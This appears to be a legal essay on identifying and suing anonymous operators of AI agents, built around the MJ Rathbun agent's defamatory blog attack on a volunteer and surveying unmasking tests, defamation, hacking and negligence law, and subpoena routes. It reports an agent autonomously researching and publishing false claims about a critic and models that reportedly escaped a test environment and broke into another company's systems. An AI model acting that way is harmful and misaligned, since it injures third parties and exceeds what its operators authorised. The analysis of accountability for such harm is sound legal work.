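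New York recently joined the *Dendrite* group. According to Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief*, a company called GSB sought to subpoena Google's records on BehindMLM, a blogger who had called its business a Ponzi scheme and had received threats of violence. A trial judge granted the subpoena without requiring any preliminary evidence. The appeals court unanimously reversed and told lower courts to require notice, look for a prima facie case of defamation and balance the equities.

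### A plaintiff who passed

Plaintiffs with good evidence get anonymous defendants' names. In *Doe I v. Individuals* (2008), two women sued 39 anonymous users of AutoAdmit, a discussion site popular with law students. One, a Yale law student known in the case as Doe II, had been the subject of sexual and threatening posts for about two years. She subpoenaed AT&T to identify a user called AK47. AT&T notified the subscriber, who asked the federal court in Connecticut to quash the subpoena.

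Judge Christopher Droney considered a good-faith test too easy on plaintiffs and a summary-judgment test too hard on them, so he required a prima facie case. Lexplug's *Doe I v. Individuals* summarises how Doe II made one. AK47 had listed her by name among his "gay lovers", a statement about her sexual behaviour that could put off employers. He had published it to a wide audience, and she had evidence of damage to her reputation. Droney refused to quash the subpoena. AK47 had also written that she should be raped, but the libel finding rested on the "gay lovers" post because it made a false claim about her.

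Someone in Shambaugh's position would have a harder time. Most of what the MJ Rathbun agent wrote about his motives, such as the accusations of prejudice and insecurity, would probably count as opinion. The personal details it invented are a better basis for a claim, but he would have to show that they were defamatory as well as false. He would also have to address fault, which is difficult if the operator never ordered the post. Giving notice might be easier than it looks, because *Dendrite* suggests posting it where the dispute took place. The operator evidently followed the agent's blog, since they published their statement there.

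Judges can be less exacting when nobody opposes the request. In *OBI Pharma v. Does* (2017), a drug company asked a federal court in southern California, without the posters taking part, to let it identify people who had accused it of crimes on a health website. The judge found both parts of *Highfields* satisfied and reasoned that a refusal would leave the company with no remedy. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Four Health Care Company v. John Doe Cases* (2017), describes this case and another in which a company lost under a *Dendrite*-type test but got some of the names anyway, because the defendants had accidentally put them on the public docket. The judge let the company add those names to its complaint without passing any First Amendment test, because the test applies only to a plaintiff seeking discovery. A victim who traces an agent's operator through public clues could avoid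 the tests in the same way.

### Are an agent's words the operator's speech?

In all of these cases, the courts assumed that a person wrote the words. An operator who wants the same protection has to show a connection to text that a language model produced and that the operator may not have read.

The operator's best argument is that people have always spoken through tools and other people. A politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech is still speaking. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent a blog, let it publish there and gave it a personality file with an instruction to champion free speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that letting the government decide what an AI may output is clearly worse. Readers also have a constitutional interest in receiving ideas, whoever or whatever composed them.

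Readers' interest in receiving speech is a weaker argument for protecting anonymity than for opposing censorship, because readers can still read a post after a court has identified the operator behind it. Their interest suffers only if fear of exposure discourages other operators from publishing, which is plausible but hard to measure.

The opposing argument is that no human meant these words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) relies on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without any intention to communicate. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies. She wondered whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and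 the tool decides what is hateful. An operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" has left even more to the software. On this view, the words had no author whose choices *McIntyre* could protect.

This argument is incomplete because the operator certainly chose to keep their own name off the account. *McIntyre* concerned that same choice. The harder question is whether the choice deserves protection when the operator did not know what the agent would publish.

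### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that Character Technologies developed, modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway thought they had not explained how it was similar. She cited Barrett's doubts and noted that a chatbot is not a person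 with rights of its own.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, thought Judge Conway's ruling in the Character AI lawsuit was plainly wrong. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have considered who the speaker was. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal and, in its brief, accused Conway of breaking with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

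The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the issue. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the companies also settled several similar suits. The issue has since come up in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow told a federal court in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

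*Garcia* is weak authority against an anonymous operator. Conway left the First Amendment issue open, her ruling binds no other court, and the case concerned a company's liability for private conversations with its customers. The companies also had more to gain from First Amendment protection. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that it would defeat most negligence claims over chatbot output. It would help the operator of a defamatory agent much less, since defamation is unlawful even when a human writes every word. The victim would only have to pass an unmasking test.

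For that reason, a cautious judge might assume that the agent's post is the operator's speech and apply the test. A victim with good evidence would still get the name, and the judge could rule on the subpoena without deciding a difficult constitutional question about language models.

### The operator's dilemma

An operator who does have to argue the point seems to face a dilemma, because disowning the agent's words weakens their claim to be an anonymous speaker, while standing by them concedes authorship and makes the defamation case easier to prove.

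Doe can largely avoid this dilemma by arguing in the alternative, as lawyers routinely do. The federal rules allow a defendant to plead inconsistent defences, so Doe's lawyer could argue that the post is protected opinion if it is Doe's speech, and that the plaintiff has no case against Doe if it isn't. Neither argument requires Doe to admit anything. The platform can also raise the First Amendment on its user's behalf, as Twitter and Reddit have done, in which case Doe need not take a position.

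The plaintiff has a similar problem. To win a defamation claim, they must show that the operator is legally responsible for publishing the post, which makes it awkward to argue that the operator did not speak for the purposes of the First Amendment. The two positions can be reconciled, since the law sometimes holds people responsible for things they did not intend to say, but a plaintiff who insists that no human was behind the words undermines their own claim.

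An operator may also be able to claim anonymity without claiming authorship. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to name both the people who wrote or printed them and the people who had them distributed. That suggests the right to anonymity extends to someone who circulates another person's words. An operator could say that they ran an anonymous publication and let software write its posts. They would still concede a role in publishing the post at issue, which may be most of what the plaintiff needs, but they would not concede that they wrote or approved it.

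The operator faces this dilemma when they have to state facts. Lawyers can offer alternative arguments, but a witness cannot truthfully swear both to have written a post and never to have seen it. An operator who wants to show that unmasking would endanger them may need to submit a sworn statement, which the plaintiff could later use. MJ Rathbun's operator has already publicly denied ordering or reading the attack post, and a plaintiff would quote that denial against any claim that the post was the operator's own expression.

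*Garcia* shows that avoiding the issue can also hurt defendants. Goldman noticed that the defendants relied on their users' right to receive content and avoided saying who had created it, so they could still deny being the publisher in any defamation case. But they also gave up some of their strongest arguments and, he thought, confused the judge.

### Why hackers and fraudsters get less protection

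The unmasking tests protect anonymous speech, so they offer little to someone accused of breaking into a computer or stealing money. When the man in *Wuluvarana* sought to identify the people who had taken his cryptocurrency, the court did not require a prima facie case first. Fraudsters use words, but the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. An agent that emails fake invoices would therefore be easier to investigate than one that publishes insults.

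File sharing falls in between. In *Sony Music v. Does 1-40* (2004), a federal judge in New York accepted that sharing music is expressive to a small degree, but held that this didn't protect the sharers' names from a record company with a solid claim. The Second Circuit later adopted the judge's factors for deciding such cases in *Arista*.

Some cases combine hacking and speech. In *Warren Hospital v. Does* (2013), intruders broke into a New Jersey hospital's email server and sent messages to the whole staff, comparing some employees to Hitler and accusing others of sexual misconduct. A trial judge protected the intruders' names. Crowell & Moring report that the appeals court reversed, holding that judges should not apply *Dendrite* rigorously to people who had broken in to deliver their message. Courts would probably treat the operator of an agent that hijacks someone's account to post from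 it the same way.

Impersonators can lose protection as well. When someone criticised the drug company AmerisourceBergen on a news site under the name of one of its executives, Pennsylvania courts held that the First Amendment covers anonymous and pseudonymous speakers but not people posing as someone else. The agent name MJ Rathbun, borrowed from a long-dead zoologist, looks more like a pseudonym, since hardly anyone would mistake the agent for her. The operator of an agent that signs its messages as a living person would have a weaker claim to anonymity.

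Hacking law also partly avoids the question of authorship. The technology blog Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit treated a person, not the agent, as the one who "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking statute. The victim still has to identify that person.

### Do plaintiffs abuse unmasking?

These distinctions affect how easily a plaintiff can get a name, so someone who dislikes a critic has a reason to accuse the critic of something other than defamation. Copyright claims are especially useful for this because section 512(h) allows quick subpoenas. Opponents of unmasking worry that plaintiffs want names so they can punish people outside court, and that easier procedures against AI agents would be used against human dissidents. Defenders reply that the tests exist to prevent this. The disputes over section 512(h) give some support to both sides.

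The Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, which publishes the literature of the Jehovah's Witnesses, has pursued several anonymous critics. In one case it tried to identify Darkspilver, a lifelong Witness who had posted one of its advertisements and a chart on Reddit. A federal court in California refused to let it do so in *In re DMCA Subpoena to Reddit Inc* (2020). The court held that the posts were fair use, the exception that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, so Watch Tower had no plausible copyright claim.

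Watch Tower's latest target is another member, known as J. Doe. In 2024 Doe used Google's tool to translate a Watch Tower pamphlet from Tagalog into rough English and shared a link to it on a Reddit forum for doubting and former Witnesses. Forum members thought the pamphlet might announce changes to the church's practice of shunning dissenters. Watch Tower complained to Google in July 2025, and Google disabled access to the document. More than four months later, Watch Tower obtained a subpoena for Doe's identity and the IP addresses used to open the account.

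In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena* for Doe, calling Watch Tower's copyright claim a pretext. Most of Doe's friends, relatives and colleagues are Jehovah's Witnesses, and Doe could lose all of them if the church learned Doe's identity. EFF is Doe's advocate and is inferring Watch Tower's motives, but a claim over one free pamphlet that was already offline is a weak reason to need someone's name. Google agreed to withhold the records until the court ruled on the motion.

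Watch Tower had also subpoenaed Cloudflare, which provided proxy services to a website where Doe kept an archive of church publications and tools for analysing them. On 21 July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to quash that subpoena. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic*, the judge accepted that Doe's analytical tools had a new purpose but thought that publishing whole texts went further than the criticism required. The fair-use factors were mixed, which was not enough to defeat the subpoena. If Cloudflare's records identify Doe, a victory over the Google subpoena would come too late to protect Doe's anonymity.

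Goldman objects that the judge treated the danger to Doe as a matter of privacy and hardly considered free speech. He also questions whether section 512(h) covers Cloudflare, given rulings like *RIAA v. Verizon* that exclude mere carriers. The answer would determine whether people whose copyright an AI agent infringes can use this quick procedure against a proxy company.

Other judges have been more protective. In June 2026 a TikTok creator named Shafiei tried to identify a Reddit user who had posted a 27-second clip of one of his livestreams and criticized his language. Reddit refused to remove the post or identify its author, and a federal judge in California sided with Reddit because the clip was fair use. Twitter defeated an even more suspicious request in the MrMoneyBags case. According to the Northern District of California's *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter, Inc.* (2022), a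 company called Bayside Advisory, which the judge described as "mysterious", registered copyrights in the photographs only after the critical tweets appeared, and subpoenaed Twitter within weeks of the tweets.

These cases show that the tests can stop abuse, but mostly when a platform or a free-speech group is willing to pay to contest the subpoena. The tests also apply only to civil plaintiffs. Grand jury subpoenas follow different rules. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) describes a suit in which four critics of US immigration enforcement are challenging such subpoenas. Even in civil cases, Doe has to find out about the subpoena in time. J. Doe learned of the subpoena to Google by chance, from a YouTube video that discussed it.

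## What claim can be made if the operator never ordered the harm?

MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading it beforehand. If such an operator is telling the truth, the victim needs a legal theory that makes a person responsible for what their software did unsupervised. The victim needs this theory before learning the operator's name, because a court that demands a prima facie case may ask for evidence of fault (that the defendant acted knowingly, recklessly or carelessly). The best evidence of fault is in the operator's messages and settings, which the victim cannot demand without first finding the operator.

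### Proving fault before discovery

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) addresses a similar problem. In Delaware, a public figure suing for libel must show that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement about them, and that readers would understand it as defamatory. They must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Cahill, the plaintiff, could support every element except malice with a printout of the page, statements from readers and his own sworn account of the facts. Malice depended on what an unknown person had been thinking, so the court required evidence only of the elements "within his control". Judge Stephens argued for the same exception in a 2014 concurring opinion in the Michigan case *Gus Ghanam v. John Does*.

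Plaintiffs who are not public figures usually have to prove only negligence, a standard *Cahill* did not need to discuss. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anonymous Bloggers and Defamation*, the exception covers negligence too, because a court cannot assess it without knowing who the defendant is. This reasoning seems to fit AI agents well, because whether an operator was careful depends on what they told the agent, what they let it do alone and whether they checked its work, which outsiders can rarely see.

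But negligence is an objective test based on what a reasonable person would have done, not what the defendant was thinking, so some of the evidence may be public. If an agent's blog shows long posts appearing back to back, faster than anyone could have checked them, a judge might expect the plaintiff to point that out. Offering no evidence of fault is also riskier in states that follow *Dendrite*, which calls for evidence on every element and has no stated exception for fault.

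### Defamation

A defendant publishes a statement by communicating it to someone other than the plaintiff, and under the traditional American rule, doing so negligently is enough. According to the media-law blog Inforrm, who publishes an AI-generated statement is one of the hardest open questions in the field. The question is probably easier to answer for an operator like MJ Rathbun's than for a chatbot company, because that operator gave the agent a public blog and told it to post there frequently.

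The leading American decision on defamation by AI is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on three independent grounds, which *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) sets out. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he confirmed within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Second, Walters had not shown fault. Third, he had admitted that the statement did not harm him.

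Cason's ruling on fault matters most for operators. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that she measured negligence by what a reasonable publisher of ordinary skill would have done in OpenAI's place. Walters offered no evidence of that standard or of how OpenAI fell short of it, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The ABA Journal reports that Walters's lawyer argued a prudent man would not "unleash" a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason rejected that argument. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, and that Walters was in effect asking for liability without fault.

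A plaintiff cannot rely only on the fact that someone ran an agent capable of defamation. The plaintiff must identify a precaution the operator should have taken, such as reading posts about named people before they went online, and offer evidence that careful operators take it. That should be easier against someone who told an agent "you respond, dont ask me" than against a company with an expert on its safeguards.

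The other two grounds would help an operator much less. MJ Rathbun's post was public, and some readers took its side. Lambert notes that *Walters* is one trial court's view and leaves open what happens when many people see the output, when they believe it, or when the plaintiff tells the company that it is wrong. The last question has since come up in *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois that a judge allowed to proceed in part in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports the plaintiff's new allegation that, long after he complained, Google's AI summaries kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence. Google had not yet answered. A plaintiff could make a similar allegation against an operator who leaves a post online after learning that it is false.

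If the victim is a public figure, the operator can use inattention as a defence. Someone who never read a post can hardly have known that it was false, and not looking is stronger evidence of carelessness than of recklessness. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he cites Google's own chatbot as evidence of that intent. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory. According to Claims Journal (2026), the Delaware judge thought it too early to rule the theory out on a motion to dismiss.

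Someone harmed by an agent might quote the agent's account of its instructions. The agent MJ Rathbun published one, and Shambaugh found that the personality file in it matched the operator's version apart from some missing lines at the end. The match is some evidence that the account is accurate, but both versions appeared on a blog that the operator could edit, and language models readily generate made-up explanations for their behaviour.

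### Hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, but it requires intent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, considers who could be liable for an intrusion like that. The lawyers found no ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and relied on two older cases.

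In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker sent a remote software update that did unintended damage to a vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. *Bowen* is especially relevant to a Doe plaintiff because the court ruled only on the complaint.

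Cohen and colleagues also point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They think that disabling a capable model's safeguards and connecting it to outside networks could count as reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car. Someone who sets up an agent to fix scientific software and later finds that it has broken into a server made no such choice. To show intent, the plaintiff would need evidence such as an instruction to get in by any means, or proof that the operator learned of the intrusion and let it continue.

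The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps the plaintiff show that the operator accessed the computer. Perplexity's browser included an AI assistant that could shop on Amazon for its user. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person and not a tool, "however advanced". Since the user's own browser contacted Amazon, the user accessed it. By that logic, an operator who runs an agent on their own machine accesses whatever the agent accesses. But Perplexity's users had told the assistant to go to Amazon, and the court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen, another law firm, adds that the court did not decide whether a developer could be responsible for an agent under tort law.

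California's hacking law is broader, because it also covers a person who causes the access. A nonprofit is relying on it to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes wording from the complaint that still requires a defendant to act "[k]nowingly and without permission", so an operator who did not know what the agent was doing could contest this claim too.

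### Negligence and agency law

The plaintiff can claim negligence, which does not require intent. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. According to a California Legislature analysis, people in that state are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". An agent running on someone's computer arguably falls within that rule.

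Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Civil Code § 1714.46*). They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. MJ Rathbun's operator therefore could not tell a Californian court that the agent acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding assistant to attack a volunteer. That argument was reasonable in February 2026, when no agent was known to have done this. Later operators will find it harder to make because the incident was widely reported.

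The plaintiff must also show what adequate supervision would have involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that norms for reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging, which makes a breach harder to prove. It also quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A false blog post is weaker evidence of carelessness, because careful publishers also make mistakes.

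Courts generally do not let plaintiffs avoid the rules of defamation by suing for negligence over an injury to reputation, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A negligence claim is therefore more promising when an agent damages equipment or causes physical injury than when it insults someone.

Agency law makes an employer liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, so a plaintiff usually still has to prove the operator's own fault, such as carelessness. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Responsibility therefore stays with a person, and the operator can't use an employer's usual excuse that the worker had gone off on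 a "frolic" of their own.

### A complaint from public evidence

A plaintiff in Shambaugh's position could allege the following without any subpoena:

1. In February 2026 Doe operated an AI agent called MJ Rathbun and controlled its GitHub account and blog.
2. Doe told the agent to check for mentions of itself on a schedule, respond to them and "blog frequently".
3. Doe gave the agent, or let it keep, a personality file with the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out".
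4. Doe did not read posts before they went online. Doe's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment Doe usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".
5. On 11 February the agent published a post that named the plaintiff and made a specific false statement of fact, which the complaint quotes.
6. Doe then learned of the angry reaction, told the agent to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days with the post still online.
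7. Readers believed the statement, and it damaged the plaintiff's reputation.

Most of this comes from the operator's own statement. Courts usually admit a party's own words against them, but the plaintiff would first have to connect Doe to the statement. Its appearance on the agent's blog is good evidence of the connection.

The plaintiff seems to have a fairly strong argument that Doe published the post, because Doe provided the blog, asked for frequent posts and arranged not to see them first. The plaintiff can swear that the quoted statement is false, but showing that it is defamatory is harder. In *Cahill*, the Delaware court thought that readers take blogs as opinion and not as a source of facts. But that was in 2005, and a long, researched post about a named person's work reads more like reporting than the two short insults in that case did.

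The best evidence of fault is Doe's reply telling the agent not to ask, because it suggests that Doe discouraged the agent from checking with a human. Doe would answer that the instruction concerned comments on code, and would quote the personality file's "only real rule", which told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh himself found the file unremarkable and saw no sign in it of the tricks people use to defeat a model's safeguards. A judge could reasonably find the evidence of negligence sufficient for a subpoena and still doubt that it would win at trial.

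The six days show that Doe made a choice after the post appeared, but not that Doe knew it was false, since an operator can see that people are angry without knowing which sentence is untrue. The plaintiff could get evidence of knowledge by posting a specific correction where the agent would report it to Doe, and saving proof. The comments siding with the agent help to show harm, but the plaintiff needs to show that people believed the false statement, not just that they disliked Matplotlib's policy.

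These allegations would not support a hacking claim, because the agent used its own accounts. Most victims would also have less evidence, because most hidden operators will presumably not publish a description of how they supervised their agent. Without that description, the plaintiff would have only the post, the activity log and whatever the agent disclosed, and would depend heavily on the *Cahill* exception.

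### Does autonomy excuse the operator?

The opposing view is that an operator cannot intend or foresee what an autonomous system decides for itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user's request was too general to show that they wanted or expected the copying. In the paper's words, the AI's autonomy "becomes a shield" for the people involved. MJ Rathbun's operator could make a similar argument, particularly if the agent wrote the combative lines in its own personality file.

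A plaintiff can point to the operator's other conduct, such as choosing the agent's goals, letting it rewrite them, giving it a public blog and leaving it on. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the German internet research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for operating a system that can produce harmful ones, and suggests that the second may suit the Shambaugh case better.

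Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court treat the agent's goal-directed behaviour as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then determine how the developer, the operator and any others contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among them. The agent would not become a legal person, and the court would still decide who is liable under existing doctrines.

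The proposal is most convincing on safety features, because someone chose whether the agent needed approval before posting. It is less convincing on intent. An agent that researches a critic and publishes an attack is plainly pursuing a goal, but the goal may have come from the model's training, from the agent's own edits or from other bots. MJ Rathbun had spent time among other agents on Moltbook, and its operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Inferring the operator's intent from the agent's behaviour would assume that the goal came from the operator, which is the point in dispute. The file included an instruction to notify the user of any changes, so the agent's message history might show whether the operator knew about that line, but a plaintiff could get those messages only after identifying the operator.

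## Which records lead from an agent to its operator?

An agent needs accounts, a machine to run on and a language model, and somebody has to set these up and usually pay for them. The companies that supply them keep subscriber records such as names, payment details and login addresses. A victim can start with the platform where the agent did the harm and use each company's records to identify the next company to ask.

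### The platform and the email provider

MJ Rathbun used GitHub for its code, comments and blog. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* list what the company will produce in response to a civil subpoena, including the names, email addresses and billing information on the account, the date and IP address of its registration, and the IP addresses used to access it "at a specified time or event relevant to the investigation".

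The plaintiff therefore has to choose carefully which times to request IP addresses for. Addresses from when the agent was posting probably belong to its virtual machine. The registration address is more promising, because a person may have opened the account from their own browser. The address from when the operator's statement appeared on the blog is also promising, since a person seems to have written the statement and may have uploaded it too.

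GitHub won't give a civil plaintiff the full access log, which would show every login over a period, because it requires a search warrant or a type of court order that exists only for criminal investigations. It also requires a warrant for private repositories, where an operator might keep an agent's configuration. It asks for at least two weeks to look into a request, and it emails the account holder a copy of the subpoena before disclosing any records.

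GitHub (2026) sets no fixed retention period in its privacy statement. It keeps personal data while an account is active and for as long as it needs the data for purposes such as resolving disputes. The name and email address on an existing account should therefore still be available. Login IP addresses are less certain, because GitHub warns that it may not have kept every type of record it lists.

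The next company is the account's email provider, which Shambaugh expected to be Google. Google accepts civil subpoenas from the state court in Santa Clara County and the federal court for northern California. A California court has to reissue, or "domesticate", a subpoena from another state. Google's policy is to notify users before it discloses their data.

An email account can reveal more than the GitHub account registered with it, because people often add a phone number or a second email address in case they lose their password. Google requires only a subpoena for government requests for basic registration details and certain IP addresses. A civil plaintiff would ask for much the same records.

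### The server host and the payment company

The IP addresses from GitHub and Google lead either to an internet provider, which can identify a household, or to a company that rents out servers. A server host knows which customer rented the machine, how they paid and which IP addresses they used to log in and manage it. Those logins can be the best evidence a host has, because a person usually performs them even when an agent does everything else. The plaintiff has to give either company the exact time of the connection.

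A host may have only a false name and part of a card number. The company that processed the payment can often connect that card to a bank, and American banks have to check their customers' identities. Banks must keep the identifying details for five years after an account closes, so payment records last longer than the other records that lead to an operator. Judges have allowed subpoenas to payment companies, as in *MG Premium*.

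### The model vendor

OpenAI (2026) explains how lawyers can serve it with a civil subpoena. The company accepts subpoenas from the same California courts as Google does, and notifies users before disclosure where the law allows. The subpoena has to name the product, the period and the kinds of records, and identify the account, for example by its email address. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, physical address or phone number alone.

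Because of this requirement, the plaintiff may have to get the operator's email address from GitHub before subpoenaing OpenAI. The plaintiff knows what the agent wrote and when, but not which address the operator gave to OpenAI, and has to hope that the operator used the same one for both accounts. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the plaintiff must serve OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law and the international rules on service, which would take longer.

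Anthropic's published guidance on records requests is mainly for governments. Anthropic generally asks a government seeking data about a business or API customer to approach that customer first. A Doe plaintiff cannot do this because they don't know who the customer is. Anthropic also accepts records requests by email, but that process is for law enforcement agents.

Even governments often got no data from OpenAI and Anthropic when they requested it. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for records other than content and disclosed data in 146 of them. Anthropic received 20 and disclosed data in seven. These totals do not separate refusals from searches that found no matching account, and civil plaintiffs may have more or less success than governments.

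Vendors keep the text of prompts and responses for a much shorter time than they keep billing records. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Some of its services also store conversations until the customer deletes them. Customers can request zero data retention, which keeps their text out of the logs, but OpenAI must approve it. A hobbyist's account would probably have the standard 30-day limit.

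*How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same standard period for Anthropic's API. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. An agent that breaks into computers may well trigger a flag, but one that drafts an insulting blog post is less likely to.

Anthropic's technical documentation, *API and data retention*, describes prompts and outputs as "not retained by default", except for its most capable models, the Claude Fable and Mythos series, which require 30 days' retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) dates that requirement from 9 June 2026 and applies it even to customers who had zero data retention. The default for Anthropic's other models is hard to reconcile with the general 30-day period, and text sent to them may already be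 gone when a plaintiff seeks it.

### Resellers and routers

An operator can also use a vendor's model through another company. If an agent calls Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, the retained text stays with Amazon, so a plaintiff would have to subpoena Amazon rather than Anthropic for it. Anthropic has also started to let organisations keep monitoring data in cloud storage they control. A plaintiff would then have to get the text from the organisation that ran the agent.

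A router such as OpenRouter gives customers access to models from many companies through one account. The vendor's records show only that the router sent the request, so the plaintiff needs the router's records to find the customer. This adds a round of subpoenas, but it can also simplify the search. If MJ Rathbun's operator switched between vendors through a router, the router had a record of every call.

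Even without a router, switching between vendors may have made the operator easier to identify. Each vendor would normally have required an account and a payment method, and the operator would have had to keep their real name out of all of them to stay anonymous.

### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, determines which of these records a civil plaintiff can get. It applies to companies that offer the public messaging, data storage or data processing. The Act forbids them to disclose the contents of their customers' communications unless an exception applies, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court therefore refused to let Apple obtain messages about leaked product plans from an email company.

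Subscriber records get much less protection. The Act lets a company give them to anyone other than a government body, so it doesn't stop a plaintiff from subpoenaing the name, payment details and login addresses on an account. Unmasking tests and the company's own policy may still prevent disclosure.

The ban on disclosing content may not be much of an obstacle to finding an operator. Shambaugh needed a name, and the attack on him was already public. The operator's private messages to the agent would be valuable evidence of fault, but the plaintiff can demand them from the operator once the operator is a party to the case. The Act restricts the service provider and does not excuse defendants from handing over their own messages.

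### Are prompts protected content?

Whether the Act protects the prompts and responses in a model vendor's logs is unsettled, but the vendors act as if it does. Anthropic classifies prompts and responses as content, and names and email addresses as non-content, in its reports on government requests. OpenAI's policy for government agencies (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses content to law enforcement.

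The case for protection is that a customer sends text to the vendor's computers for processing and gets the result back. The Act covers material that a company receives this way, including what it creates by processing that material. A language model's response seems to fit that description, although Congress was thinking of businesses that rented time on someone else's computer.

There are two arguments that the Act does not protect prompts. First, the vendor may be the recipient of a prompt, and the recipient of a message is normally free to disclose it. Second, the Act protects material held by a processing service only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer, without authority to look at it for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their logs partly to detect misuse, which looks like a purpose of their own. A vendor would answer that checking for abuse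 is part of running the service, as filtering spam is for an email company.

Safety scores also pose a problem, because a label such as "harassment" is a record that the company made but reveals something about what the customer wrote. OpenAI's logs can include the outputs of classifiers, programs that label text by type, and Anthropic can keep its scores years after it deletes the text.

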